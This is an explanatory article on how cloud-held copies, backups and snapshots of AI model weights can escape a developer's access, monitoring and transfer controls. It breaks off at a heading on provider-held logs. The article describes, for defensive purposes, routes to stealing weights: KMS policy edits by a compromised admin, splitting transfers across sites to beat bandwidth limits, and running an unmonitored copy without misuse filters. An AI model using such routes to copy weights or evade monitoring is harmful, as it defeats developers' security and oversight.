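# Copies of AI model weights, data and logs held by cloud and hosting providers: do they bypass the developer's security controls?

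## What do cloud and hosting providers hold copies of?

A large AI model is stored as a set of very big files. The company that trained it seldom keeps those files only on its own machines, because training and running a model take large numbers of specialised chips, and developers rent many of these. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that give up physical control of the hardware their models run on. CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI, lists OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and Google among its customers on its security page, although Google runs a large cloud of its own.

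When a developer uses a cloud or hosting provider, its model weights, data and usage logs pass through storage, backups and memory that the provider operates. The developer protects its own copies with permissions, approvals, monitoring and limits on outbound transfers, but copies held elsewhere may not have the same controls. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model. One is through "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which the report classes as an attack that bypasses the main security system.

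### The parties

The developer is the organisation that trained and owns the model. An infrastructure cloud rents out virtual machines, storage, networks and accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do a model's arithmetic), and the developer builds its own service on top. In a managed model service, the cloud provider runs the model and sells access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples. The same few companies sell both kinds of service, sometimes to the same developer.

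A model-hosting site, of which Hugging Face is the best known, stores model files and makes them available to whoever the uploader permits, whether that is everyone or a few named accounts. "Provider" covers all of these hosting businesses. Outside vendors do narrower jobs, such as labelling training examples or analysing usage, and receive some of the developer's data to do them. The end customer is the person or company that sends prompts to the model and owns what is in them.

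### Why the weights are enough

A model's weights are the huge collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. To answer a prompt, a program turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed order of multiplications and additions, called the architecture. The program can do this calculation without the developer's permission or servers.

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use it. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

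Some of a commercial model's safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers, account checks and staff who look for misuse, are separate from the weights, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. A copy does include safeguards that come from training, such as a learned tendency to refuse certain requests, but these are not much of an obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that whoever obtains the weights could remove these safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a thief also lacks the reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution that a company has.

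The files are large, though not unmanageably so. One trillion weights at one byte each come to

10¹² × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte,

and at two bytes each, to two terabytes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. RAND regards this bulk as a help to defenders, because a transfer of that size is easier to notice and stop. That seems right for a transfer out through the developer's own network. It is less obviously right for a copy between two storage systems inside one cloud, or for a drive that somebody carries out of a building: a terabyte fits on an ordinary consumer disk.

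### From training to service

Copies of all or part of a model can exist in at least ten places between the first training run and the scrapping of the last disk. Developers make some of these copies deliberately, while the provider's systems create others during normal operation.

| Copy | What it can hold | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The weights at one moment during or after training | Developer, on purpose |
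| Storage replica | Encrypted pieces of any stored file | Provider, by default |
| Copy in another region | A full set of weights, ready to serve | Developer, on purpose; on a managed service, the provider |
| Snapshot | Everything on a disk or virtual machine at one moment | Developer, by command or on a schedule |
| Backup | Files, disks, databases, logs | Developer, on purpose; provider, by default, for disaster recovery |
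| Machine image | A template for starting identical machines, with weights if someone built them in | Developer, on purpose |
| Cache | Weights kept close to the chips; intermediate results of users' conversations | Serving software, automatically, under whoever runs the service |
| Accelerator memory | The weights, ready for calculation | Whoever starts the model; no model runs without it |
| Crash dump | The contents of memory when a program or machine failed | System software, automatically, where someone has left the feature on |
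| Retired disk | Whatever the disk last stored | Provider, by default |

The first kind of copy is the checkpoint, a saved state of a training run. During training the weights change continuously and, according to Jain and colleagues, stay on a small number of tightly managed clusters. Machines fail often at this scale, and *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how clouds run language models, calls hardware faults an unavoidable operational reality. The training program therefore saves its progress at intervals, and a long run can leave many checkpoints, the last of them nearly as valuable as the finished model.

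The finished weights may then exist unencrypted in the developer's storage until someone encrypts them for deployment. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted version straight after that, since it would be an easier target than the encrypted one. Limiting the number of copies can be hard because several teams need the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, lists training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) as work that requires direct access.

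Cloud storage holds even a single file as many pieces and copies. Google Cloud splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes, encrypts each under its own key, spreads the chunks over its storage systems and replicates them for backup and disaster recovery. A terabyte of weights becomes hundreds of chunks, each with replicas that the developer did not specifically request. Snapshots and machine images are also separate objects, which Google Cloud encrypts separately from the original disks.

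The number of full copies grows once the model goes into service. The checkpoint used for inference no longer changes, and developers replicate it across rented accelerators in many places. At startup, a server loads the weights from storage into its ordinary memory and then into the accelerator's memory, where they may stay for as long as the service runs. Some services shut down when idle to save money. Noor and colleagues report that restarting one takes from tens of seconds to minutes, largely because gigabytes of weights have to be moved. Operators therefore have an obvious reason to keep a cached copy nearby. The same machines also cache intermediate results for each conversation, which can fill tens of gigabytes of accelerator memory in a single long session. These caches are derived from what customers typed and contain no weights.

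Weights are unencrypted inside the accelerator. According to Jain and colleagues, this is true even of recent NVIDIA chips with confidential computing switched on, because it restricts who may read the memory but does not encrypt the contents. Memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, but a memory dump can save them to a file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention memory dumps among the debugging features that someone could use to get around an accelerator's protections.

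When a developer offers a model through a managed service, the provider holds a copy that the developer cannot access. *Data protection*, part of the Bedrock documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), describes one such service. In each region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one account per developer, makes a "deep copy" of that developer's "inference and training software" into it, and runs the model from there. AWS does not mention weights, but Bedrock needs them to answer prompts. The Bedrock team owns these accounts and the developer cannot enter them, so the developer has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. The developer's own internal permissions and approvals probably cannot apply there either.

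Cloud providers can also keep copies of prompts and answers. In one Bedrock mode, AWS may retain them for its staff to review, and some developers require this review before customers can use their models. Only a separate setting guarantees zero retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

### Encryption, keys and the control plane

Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key. Encryption at rest protects a checkpoint on a disk, so someone who pulls the disk out of the rack can't read it. Encryption in transit protects the checkpoint from anyone tapping the cable as it moves from a storage system to a server. Protecting the checkpoint in use is harder because an accelerator can only multiply numbers that it can read. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size. The practical substitute is a trusted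 execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware prevents even the operating system from accessing.

Clouds usually encrypt stored data with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. For a checkpoint, the storage system ends up holding

stored file = Encrypt(data key, weights)
wrapped key = Encrypt(wrapping key, data key)

and it can safely keep the two results side by side, because neither is of any use without the wrapping key. The arrangement, which engineers call envelope encryption, also saves work. To put a terabyte file under a different wrapping key, as AWS points out in its guide to the subject, the owner re-encrypts only the data key, which for the usual AES-256 cipher is 32 bytes long.

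The wrapping key is held in a key management service, or KMS. AWS keeps its customers' root keys inside tamper-resistant hardware modules, and they never leave unencrypted, so a program has to call the KMS to open a file. Google's storage works in a similar way. When a service needs a chunk of a checkpoint, the storage system sends the wrapped data key to a central key store. The key store checks that the storage system may use the wrapping key, unwraps the data key, returns it and logs the event. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that reading the weights therefore depends on being authorised in the KMS's policy rather than on knowing a key.

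The key's owner writes that policy. Under Google Cloud's default encryption, Google owns and manages the wrapping keys, and one key typically covers data from several customers. A developer can instead choose a customer-managed key, which it can create, restrict and destroy, but the provider's services still need to use that key to work. For example, if a company encrypts a customised model on Bedrock with its own key, AWS creates a "grant" that lets Bedrock access and use the key.

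The control plane is a cloud's administrative interface. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes it from the data plane, which handles ordinary work such as reading a file from a storage bucket. Creating the bucket or launching a new virtual machine is a control-plane action. An administrator can also use the control plane to take a snapshot of a disk full of weights without opening any of its files. Because the same interface can duplicate machines and rewrite security policies, control-plane permissions are at least as sensitive as permission to read the weights directly.

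### Who has to protect what

Cloud companies publish a division of security duties between themselves and their customers, usually called a "shared responsibility model". CoreWeave's version for rented infrastructure makes the customer, here the developer, responsible for encryption, backups, disaster-recovery plans and access rules. CoreWeave is responsible for the operating system, hardware drivers, network and buildings. Under these terms, the developer is still responsible for an old backup that it made and forgot.

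The division of control between developer and provider varies. In the set-up that Jain and colleagues describe, the developer controls the whole virtual machine, including the software that would write a crash dump. Under CoreWeave's division, the operating system belongs to the provider. A developer that uses several clouds therefore cannot assume that the same answer about dumps or disk images applies to all of them.

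With a managed model service, the cloud provider takes on more of the work. Microsoft is responsible for the AI infrastructure, model hosting and the platform's built-in safeguards, while customers protect their own data, accounts and access rights. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides AI duties into platform, application and usage, and the split depends on how finished a product the customer buys. The customer in these schemes is the business that sends the prompts. The developer whose weights sit on the platform is a supplier, and the schemes leave it out because they divide duties only between provider and customer. Its protection has to come from its contract with the cloud provider or from the technical design.

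In the design described in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator manages the host machines, storage, monitoring and incident response, but has no access to unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The developer has no access to the end customer's stored data or operational logs. This design depends on confidential computing, and Jain and colleagues say most inference today runs without it.

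## How can a copy get round the developer's security controls?

Most security controls are checks that one particular system runs before it hands over a file. When somebody requests a checkpoint from a developer's storage, software there checks the person's permissions, may require a colleague's approval, logs the request and limits how fast data can leave the network. If a second system holds a copy of the checkpoint, a request sent there goes through only that system's checks. The developer's approval software may never run, and a thief who takes this route does not need to defeat the developer's controls.

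Encryption can protect copies as well as the original because it changes the file itself. If a developer encrypts its weights before uploading them, under a key that it alone controls, every replica, snapshot and backup of that file is also unreadable without the key, including copies the developer doesn't know about. But when a cloud's storage system encrypts a file on arrival, it also decrypts the file for anybody with permission to read it, and that person receives usable weights. This kind of encryption protects the disk, but it doesn't stay with a file that someone has downloaded or copied into another account.

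### Anthropic's controls and the second copy

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one developer's controls. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a tier of protection in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. The ASL-3 protections Anthropic activated in May 2025 are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, was one of these, and applied the protections as a precaution. They include more than 100 new security controls, and the company highlights four: two-party control, endpoint software control, change management and limits on outbound transfers.

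Two-party control applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. This makes one stolen account less likely to expose the weights. But if a cloud administrator can copy a disk containing the weights without going through the approval system, one stolen account is again enough to expose them.

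Endpoint software control lets only approved programs run on employees' computers, which stops less sophisticated malware. It also partly protects a second copy held by a provider, because attackers can use an infected laptop to steal the login for a cloud account. It doesn't stop a thief who gets in through the provider and never touches an Anthropic computer.

Anthropic applies change management to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Every change needs a cryptographic signature, some changes need additional reviews, and named teams own the critical parts. But a provider that runs the model also runs its own software around it, and Anthropic's reviewers presumably don't see changes to that software.

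A copy held by a provider can also escape the developer's monitoring. Anthropic collects security events in a central log, raises automatic alerts about suspicious activity and plants decoys. The October 2024 plans on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) mention fake model weights among the decoys. An intruder who reads a genuine copy in another company's storage never encounters the fake one. The central log can show an event on a provider's system only if the provider records it and passes it on.

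The remaining security measures in the 2025 report are permissions limited to what each job needs, hardware login keys, session timeouts, separated networks, restricted storage locations and secure destruction of old media. How many of these apply to a second copy depends on where it is stored. A snapshot in the developer's own cloud account is still subject to the developer's account-wide rules. A copy in an account that the provider owns, such as the ones AWS keeps for Bedrock, probably isn't subject to any of those rules.

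Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls, including one meant to prevent second copies. It uses the cloud's own policy system to stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. That seems the right place to intervene, because preventing a copy removes the need to guard it. Still, the rule can't remove copies made before it took effect. It also depends on the provider's software to enforce it, and it may not affect replicas that the provider's storage makes automatically.

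### Transfer limits

Anthropic regards its limits on outbound bandwidth as the most experimental of the four controls it singles out. They restrict how fast data can flow out of the environments where the weights are, which makes a large model slow to steal. The time needed to move a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so

at 1 Mbit/s: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

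at 10 Gbit/s: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

These speeds are illustrative, as Anthropic gives no figure for its own limit. In 2025 it called the controls preliminary and said it expected to eventually reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Its February 2026 report refers to "multi-terabyte" weights. A three-terabyte model would take about nine months to transfer at the slower speed and 40 minutes at the faster one.

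The limit gives the security team 93 days to notice a theft, where an unrestricted connection might give them 13 minutes, but it doesn't stop the theft by itself. A copy held elsewhere isn't subject to the limit and can leave as fast as the other system allows. Keeping several copies also weakens the protection, even if each is behind its own limit. If ten sites each hold the same terabyte behind a 1 Mbit/s limit, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in a little over nine days, with only a tenth of the traffic leaving each site.

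A transfer limit doesn't protect an encryption key either, because the key is too small. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long and takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 Mbit/s. A person could also write it on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. A thief who already has an encrypted copy from somewhere else needs only this key from the developer's network. A key management service (KMS) that never releases the wrapping key is a much better defence, but it still has to release the data key whenever a program opens the file.

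### Filters against misuse

ASL-3 also includes safeguards on what customers do with the model. The main ones are classifiers, which are separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they block only material on biological weapons. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring of past conversations, a bounty for reporting jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards), and a process for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks of a new jailbreak.

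These measures all depend on the conversation passing through Anthropic's safeguards or a partner's equivalent. Someone running a copy of the weights without these safeguards has no classifiers to get past, so retraining the classifiers makes no difference. Anthropic's bounty and its monitoring of black markets cover jailbreaks wherever people find them, but they would do little to stop misuse of such a copy.

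An authorised copy can also come with less monitoring. Anthropic offers its main commercial models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also has a separate line, Claude Gov, on AWS's clouds for secret and top-secret work. Claude Gov users need at least a Secret clearance and have to work from accredited networks. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how they used it. This was a known arrangement with vetted users, not a breach, but it shows that monitoring doesn't automatically continue when a model is hosted somewhere new.

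### When the second place has controls of its own

A copy on a provider's machines is seldom unguarded, however, and a large cloud company may well protect it better than the developer could. According to the 2025 report, Anthropic requires outside partners to have "equivalent security controls", such as multi-factor login, code review by several people, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gains access to a deployed model. Anthropic also reports that its misuse classifiers are consistent across environments and that its slower misuse monitoring runs everywhere, with some technical differences.

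This addresses much of the worry about copies that the developer knows about and has covered in a contract, but less of the worry about copies that nobody has listed. The examples don't mention limits on outbound transfers, the control that relies most on a model's large size, though the contracts may still include them because the list is not exhaustive. It is also hard for an outsider to check whether controls are "equivalent".

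Anthropic doesn't claim that its own controls are complete either. Its 2025 report lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the threats considered, and Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The report also excludes state attackers who target the company, as well as "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. According to Anthropic's change log, a revision in the same month widened the insider exclusion, which had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Whether a provider's own staff belong in this group is a separate dispute.

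The position in 2026 seems much the same. The security blog ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found ten controls in the company's latest report, matching those in February's, with caveats on six of them blacked out. Anthropic expects the job to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed. This comes close to conceding the objection's weak point, which is that some places that hold a copy will be as well guarded as the original location and others won't.

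### Who holds the key

The security of a stored copy depends heavily on whether it is encrypted and who can use the key. The table compares four ways of storing the same checkpoint with a cloud provider. In the last, the developer encrypts the file before uploading it.

| How the copy is stored | Who can read it | Would the developer see it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | Anyone with read permission; anyone who can copy the disk or carry it away | Only if the storage logs each read and the developer gets the log; a disk read directly leaves no entry |
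| Encrypted, provider-managed key | Anyone with read permission, because the storage decrypts for them; the provider | Perhaps the read, through the storage log; probably not the use of the key |
| Encrypted, customer-managed key in the provider's KMS | Anyone the key's policy allows; anyone who can edit that policy; technically, the provider | Yes, if it logs key use and policy changes, and somebody is watching |
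| Encrypted, key held outside the provider | Anyone the developer's own key system allows; anyone who has obtained a data key | Each request for the key; nothing after the key has been released |

The top two rows differ less than they appear to. A provider-managed key protects the weights from someone who has only the disk. It offers little more protection than no encryption against someone with a stolen login and permission to read the file, because the storage system treats the request as legitimate and decrypts the weights.

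With a customer-managed key, the developer writes a policy for the key. If the storage service uses the key on the reader's behalf, permission to read the file may still be enough to get the weights. If the reader needs separate permission to use the key, a thief needs both permissions. But the two may not be independent, because one administrator can often change both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit a key's policy can, in effect, decrypt whatever the key protects.

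They illustrate this with a developer that keeps its encrypted weights in AWS storage, under its own customer-managed key in AWS's KMS. An attacker who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account can find both the weights and the key through that account. A simple policy edit then gives the attacker permission to decrypt, and the KMS allows the decryption, as it is designed to do. The attacker doesn't have to break the cipher or steal the key.

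The developer has a fair chance of noticing, since a KMS can log both the edit and the decryption, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to log every decryption of the weights. Noticing in time is harder, because copying a terabyte at 10 Gbit/s takes only about 13 minutes. An administrator may also be able to switch the logging off, unless the log is kept somewhere the administrator's account can't reach. Two of the controls that Anthropic listed in 2026 are relevant to this kind of attack. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon stops working, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network. Neither would help much against an attacker working through an employee's own approved machine.

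If the key is held on a machine outside the provider, the cloud administrator no longer controls the policy, but the developer has to build and defend the key system. A thief who copies the encrypted file from the provider's storage also can't use it immediately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the thief can keep the file until the key leaks or the cipher is broken, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". They also say that encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, with less protection than the machines that run the model. Both points are sound, but they are in tension, because weaker protection makes the encrypted file easier to steal.

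The last row of the table has another gap, because the developer has to give rented machines the data key to run the model on them. Anyone who obtains the key there can open every copy of the file encrypted with it, as often as they like, without another request to the KMS, so the developer sees only one ordinary request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one KMS key, because its loss could expose them all.

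Within those limits, a key can extend some of the developer's controls to copies the developer doesn't know about. If two people have to approve each use of the wrapping key, and the key system logs each use, the approval and logging apply to every file encrypted under that key, wherever the file is stored. A key can't extend transfer limits and misuse filters, because they act on network traffic and conversations.

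### Theft, unauthorised use and alteration

Taking the weights is probably the worst thing a person can do with a copy, since the developer can't undo it. Anthropic is particularly concerned about long projects. It thinks help with a biological or chemical weapon would usually take many exchanges over a long period, which monitoring might catch but a private copy would hide.

Someone can use a model without authorisation and without stealing its weights. In April 2026, for example, contractors used Anthropic models through an improperly obtained access key, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. The developer can end this kind of access by cancelling the key. With a second copy, somebody could do the equivalent by starting the model on the machines where it is already stored and sending it prompts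 there. Only text would leave the building, far too little to trigger a transfer limit, and a rule against writing weights to outside storage would not apply. Running a large model takes many accelerators, so the first sign might be an unexpected bill.

These cases need different defences, and research on one doesn't settle questions about the others. RAND's 2024 report covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excludes misuse of a legitimate service and tampering with the model as important but separate subjects, so its 38 ways to steal a model don't cover everything that could go wrong with a copy held by a provider.

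Someone with permission to write to a file can alter it even if they can't read it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, treats altered weights as a danger alongside stolen ones, because changes can degrade a model's performance or support a targeted attack. If the weights are encrypted and only the developer holds the key, an intruder can't read them and so can't easily change them for a specific purpose. The intruder can still damage the file, delete it or replace it with an older version.

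A digital signature protects against much of this, and like encryption it can stay with the file when it is copied. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights, which changes if even one number does, and signs it with a private key. Software that loads the weights can then check the file against the signature. An older version would also pass, because its signature is genuine, so the software also has to check that it is loading the right version. RAND recommends monitoring versions as well as encrypting weights, and Anthropic requires its partners to have controls that include "integrity verification". The software has to check the file each time somebody loads it, which for a copy in long-term storage may be months or years after the change.

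## Why are backups a particular weakness?

A backup has to survive whatever happens to the original, so people keep it in a different place, often under a different account, and leave it there after the original has changed or gone. This helps with recovery from a fire or a mistaken command, but it is a weakness when the data is secret, because the controls on the original don't automatically apply to the copy.

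Backup software usually reads everything it protects, so it tends to run under an account with very broad permissions. A developer may let only a handful of people read its final checkpoint, but anyone who can restore the checkpoint from a backup can put it on a new machine, where the original file's permissions may not apply. These people are often infrastructure staff, and a list of who can read the model may well omit them.

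Backups also last longer and spread further than working copies. A training run may replace its latest checkpoint every few hours, while a monthly backup of the same storage can stay for years if nobody sets an expiry date. Google Cloud can hold redundant copies of customers' data locally, regionally or globally, depending on how the customer sets up the service.

Theft from a backup is also harder to notice. If someone damages the live weights, the service fails and engineers investigate within minutes, but a backup can go unopened for a year. Routine backup traffic looks much like theft, because backup jobs copy terabytes to another system at night. A developer that limits outbound transfers has to exempt these jobs or keep the backup inside the same perimeter as the live weights, where one intruder could reach both copies.

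### How a backup becomes readable

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups could expose a model's weights even if the system running the model is built to keep them confidential. The warning is one sentence in a passage on what their paper doesn't cover, so it is expert opinion, not a measured result. The risk arises because a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights while a machine is computing with them, but doesn't protect copies made earlier.

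A backup can capture unencrypted weights because of when it runs, even if everyone follows the rules. For example, training might finish on a Monday, leaving unencrypted weights in the developer's storage when a scheduled backup runs that night. If an engineer encrypts the weights for deployment on Tuesday and deletes the original, the live copy is protected, but Monday's backup still holds the weights in readable form.

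Snapshots can cause the same problem once a model is in service. Some servers may decrypt the weights once and write them to a local disk so that they can restart faster. A snapshot of that disk contains the decrypted weights. The cloud provider normally encrypts the snapshot, as Microsoft (2017) announced for Azure's managed disks, snapshots and images, but by default it manages the keys itself. Anyone with permission to start a machine from the snapshot can still read its contents.

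A backup may also be encrypted with a different key from the original disk. Azure customers can encrypt a disk with their own key, but the backup vault uses a key managed by Microsoft unless the customer chooses otherwise. If a developer then disables its own key, or requires two people to approve its use, this might block access to the disk but leave the backup readable.

Old checkpoints are another source of weakness, because developers tend to tighten security once a model turns out to be valuable or dangerous, by which time months of checkpoints may be in storage. Changing the storage settings does not re-encrypt them. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, when a customer switches a storage bucket to keys from its key management service (KMS), files already in the bucket keep their previous encryption, and the customer has to run a separate job to copy them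 under the new key. Files uploaded before 5 January 2023 may have no encryption at all, because AWS began encrypting every new upload on that date but, according to its *Default encryption FAQ*, did not encrypt existing files. Few models from before then would be worth much to a thief now, although datasets and source code may keep their value for longer.

### Removing the readable version

Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer two remedies for models that need SL4 or SL5, the top two of RAND's five security levels. The developer can harden the machines that train the model, then destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has encrypted a copy for deployment. Or it can train the model inside a trusted execution environment and encrypt the weights before they leave it.

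Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't estimate the burden of either remedy. Destroying files takes little computing, but researchers who fine-tune the model or study its inner workings need readable weights and would have to return to the encrypted copy each time. The developer also becomes wholly dependent on a key, and has to destroy every copy of the files, including Monday's backup.

Training in a TEE avoids that last problem, because an automatic backup of storage outside the TEE would capture only encrypted files. But it is a much bigger undertaking. The protected boundary would have to cover all the accelerators in the training run, and even the developer's own staff could not open the weights directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the design of such a system in their paper. For most developers, destroying the unencrypted files is probably the realistic option today.

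### What "encrypted by default" means

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all encrypt stored data by default, but this mainly protects against someone who steals a disk. The storage service still decrypts a backup for anyone whose login has permission to read it, including a thief using a stolen login.

AWS explains that a sharing link works the same way for encrypted and unencrypted files. A similar link that granted too much access exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's internal data, including disk backups. According to Microsoft's *Data encryption models*, Azure's storage service has full access to the encryption keys by default. Google Cloud encrypts most backup files again, each with its own key, but Google holds those keys too.

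Encrypting the file before upload also prevents the storage service from reading it. Microsoft lists reduced cloud functionality as the drawback, since other cloud services can't process data they can't read. That seems a small loss for a backup, because the cloud only has to store the file and return it.

### How long deleted data lasts

Deleting data from a cloud can take months. Google Cloud aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, in case the deletion was a mistake. Clearing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request. Backups take longest because they are large snapshots of whole systems, made daily, weekly and monthly, which Google keeps for fixed periods and then overwrites. Google commits to finishing the whole process within about 180 days.

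Microsoft's retention and deletion periods for a customer who leaves also total 180 days. When a paid subscription ends, Microsoft keeps the data in a limited account for 90 days so that the customer can retrieve it or renew. It then deletes the data, including cached and backup copies, and has committed to finishing within a further 90 days for the services that its contract terms cover.

Once any recovery period is over, these leftover copies are mostly out of reach of both the customer and a thief with the customer's login. They are exposed mainly to someone inside the provider's systems, and they are still encrypted at rest. They are therefore probably less of a danger than the backups a developer makes for itself, which have no deletion deadline. The 180 days start only when someone requests a deletion, and deleting a disk doesn't normally delete its snapshots, so a forgotten snapshot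 can still exist after the model is no longer in commercial use.

The delay also affects the advice to destroy unencrypted weights straight after deployment. The file may disappear from the developer's view the same day but remain in the provider's backups for another six months.

### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure is much faster because the owner leaves the encrypted data where it is and destroys only the key, which takes a fraction of a second. If the encryption is strong, every copy becomes useless at once, including copies in backups that haven't expired and copies that nobody can find. Google Cloud uses this method in its Cloud Storage service, but in its other storage, computing and database products it marks the space as free and overwrites it over time.

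The current US government guidance on the subject is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which replaced an edition of 2014. Sanitising a storage device means making the data on it infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. In its July 2025 draft, NIST describes three methods:

- Clearing overwrites data through the device's ordinary commands and stops simple attempts at recovery.
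- Purging defeats even an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable.
- Destroying leaves the device unable to store data again.

Overwriting can miss data on modern drives. In NIST's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space makes only 900 available to its user, and old data may remain in the rest. A cloud customer has no direct access to the drive at all. According to NIST's draft, cryptographic erasure may be the only viable way to purge data from cloud storage, and organisations should find out how well it works before they store anything sensitive.

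Destroying the encryption key doesn't work if a readable copy already exists. NIST advises against relying on this method when sensitive data was, or may have been, stored before encryption was turned on. For example, if a file is backed up unencrypted on Monday and encrypted on Tuesday, destroying the key leaves Monday's backup readable.

A backup can also stay readable after the developer destroys its own wrapping key, if the backup service has wrapped the file's data key under another key. Microsoft explains that when a customer replaces the wrapping key on an Azure disk, the storage service re-encrypts only the data keys. An older backup may still hold the same data key under the previous wrapping key, so the developer has to destroy that previous key too to make the backup unreadable.

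Encryption keys can be backed up too. Google Cloud backs up the wrapping keys used in its default encryption and describes them as "indefinitely recoverable". Several customers typically share a wrapping key, so Google presumably erases one customer's files by deleting the data keys for those files. The customer has little means of checking this. Microsoft tells customers who manage their own keys to always back them up, and requires settings that keep a deleted key recoverable for a time, to protect against accidental or malicious erasure. A developer that deletes such a key therefore hasn't erased the data it encrypts until the recovery period ends and every backup of the key is gone.

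NIST's draft likewise says that all copies of the key must be destroyed, and it urges caution when keys are backed up outside the device. According to NIST, the final version clarifies when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable. This matters for clouds because a key management service typically holds the wrapping key separately from the disks.

The provider disposes of retired disks. Google Cloud overwrites them with zeros and checks the result, and it crushes or shreds any that it can't erase. Google's description of this process, dated May 2024, cites NIST's 2014 guidelines. The 2025 draft of those guidelines discourages shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that fragments may still hold some. But Google encrypts the data on its drives in more than one layer, so the fragments are unlikely to be of much use.

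### Recovery without a readable copy

Developers have reason to keep backups despite these risks. Without one, a developer that lost its weights would have to pay for the training again, and an intruder, an angry employee or a faulty script can delete a model as easily as copy it. Losing logs can leave a developer unable to tell what an intruder took, and investigating a model's behaviour may require the exact checkpoint that was running at the time.

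RAND's guide to security controls recommends backing up weights regularly and storing the backups in secure locations, partly to protect against theft and partly to allow recovery after a compromise. Recovery is the stronger reason, because a backup gives a thief another target.

The developer can get most of the benefit by backing up only an encrypted file and keeping the key elsewhere. It encrypts the weights before upload with a key it uses for nothing else, so it can later destroy the key without losing other data. The key needs its own backup, but a short key is far easier to guard than a terabyte of weights. Google keeps copies of the key at the top of its own key hierarchy on secure hardware, in physical safes at several locations. Only a few employees can open the safes. A developer can also split a key into, for example, five parts, so that any three can rebuild it but any two reveal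 nothing about it.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system (KMS) offline except when a service needs to decrypt the weights. This seems especially suitable for a backup key, which may go unused for years. However, it slows recovery, and if the KMS fails, the backup can't be recovered at all. The developer therefore has to test that it can restore the file. Each test creates a readable copy of the weights, so tests should be run on a machine as well protected as the ones that run the model.

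A restored file might also differ from the one the developer stored. A signed fingerprint can reveal this, as it does for weights in service. The developer computes the fingerprint from the encrypted backup, signs it together with the model's version and the date, and stores the signed record elsewhere. An unsigned checksum kept beside the backup is much weaker, because whoever changes the file can also replace the checksum.

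RAND recommends checking the integrity of weights regularly, using hashes, checksums and digital signatures. With a signed hash of the encrypted backup, staff can check the file every month without the decryption key. Checking a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. A second signed hash, made from the unencrypted weights, lets the developer confirm after decryption that it has recovered the right model. Neither hash can reveal changes made to the weights before the backup, because the developer will have signed the altered version.

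## What can be reached through logs held by a provider?

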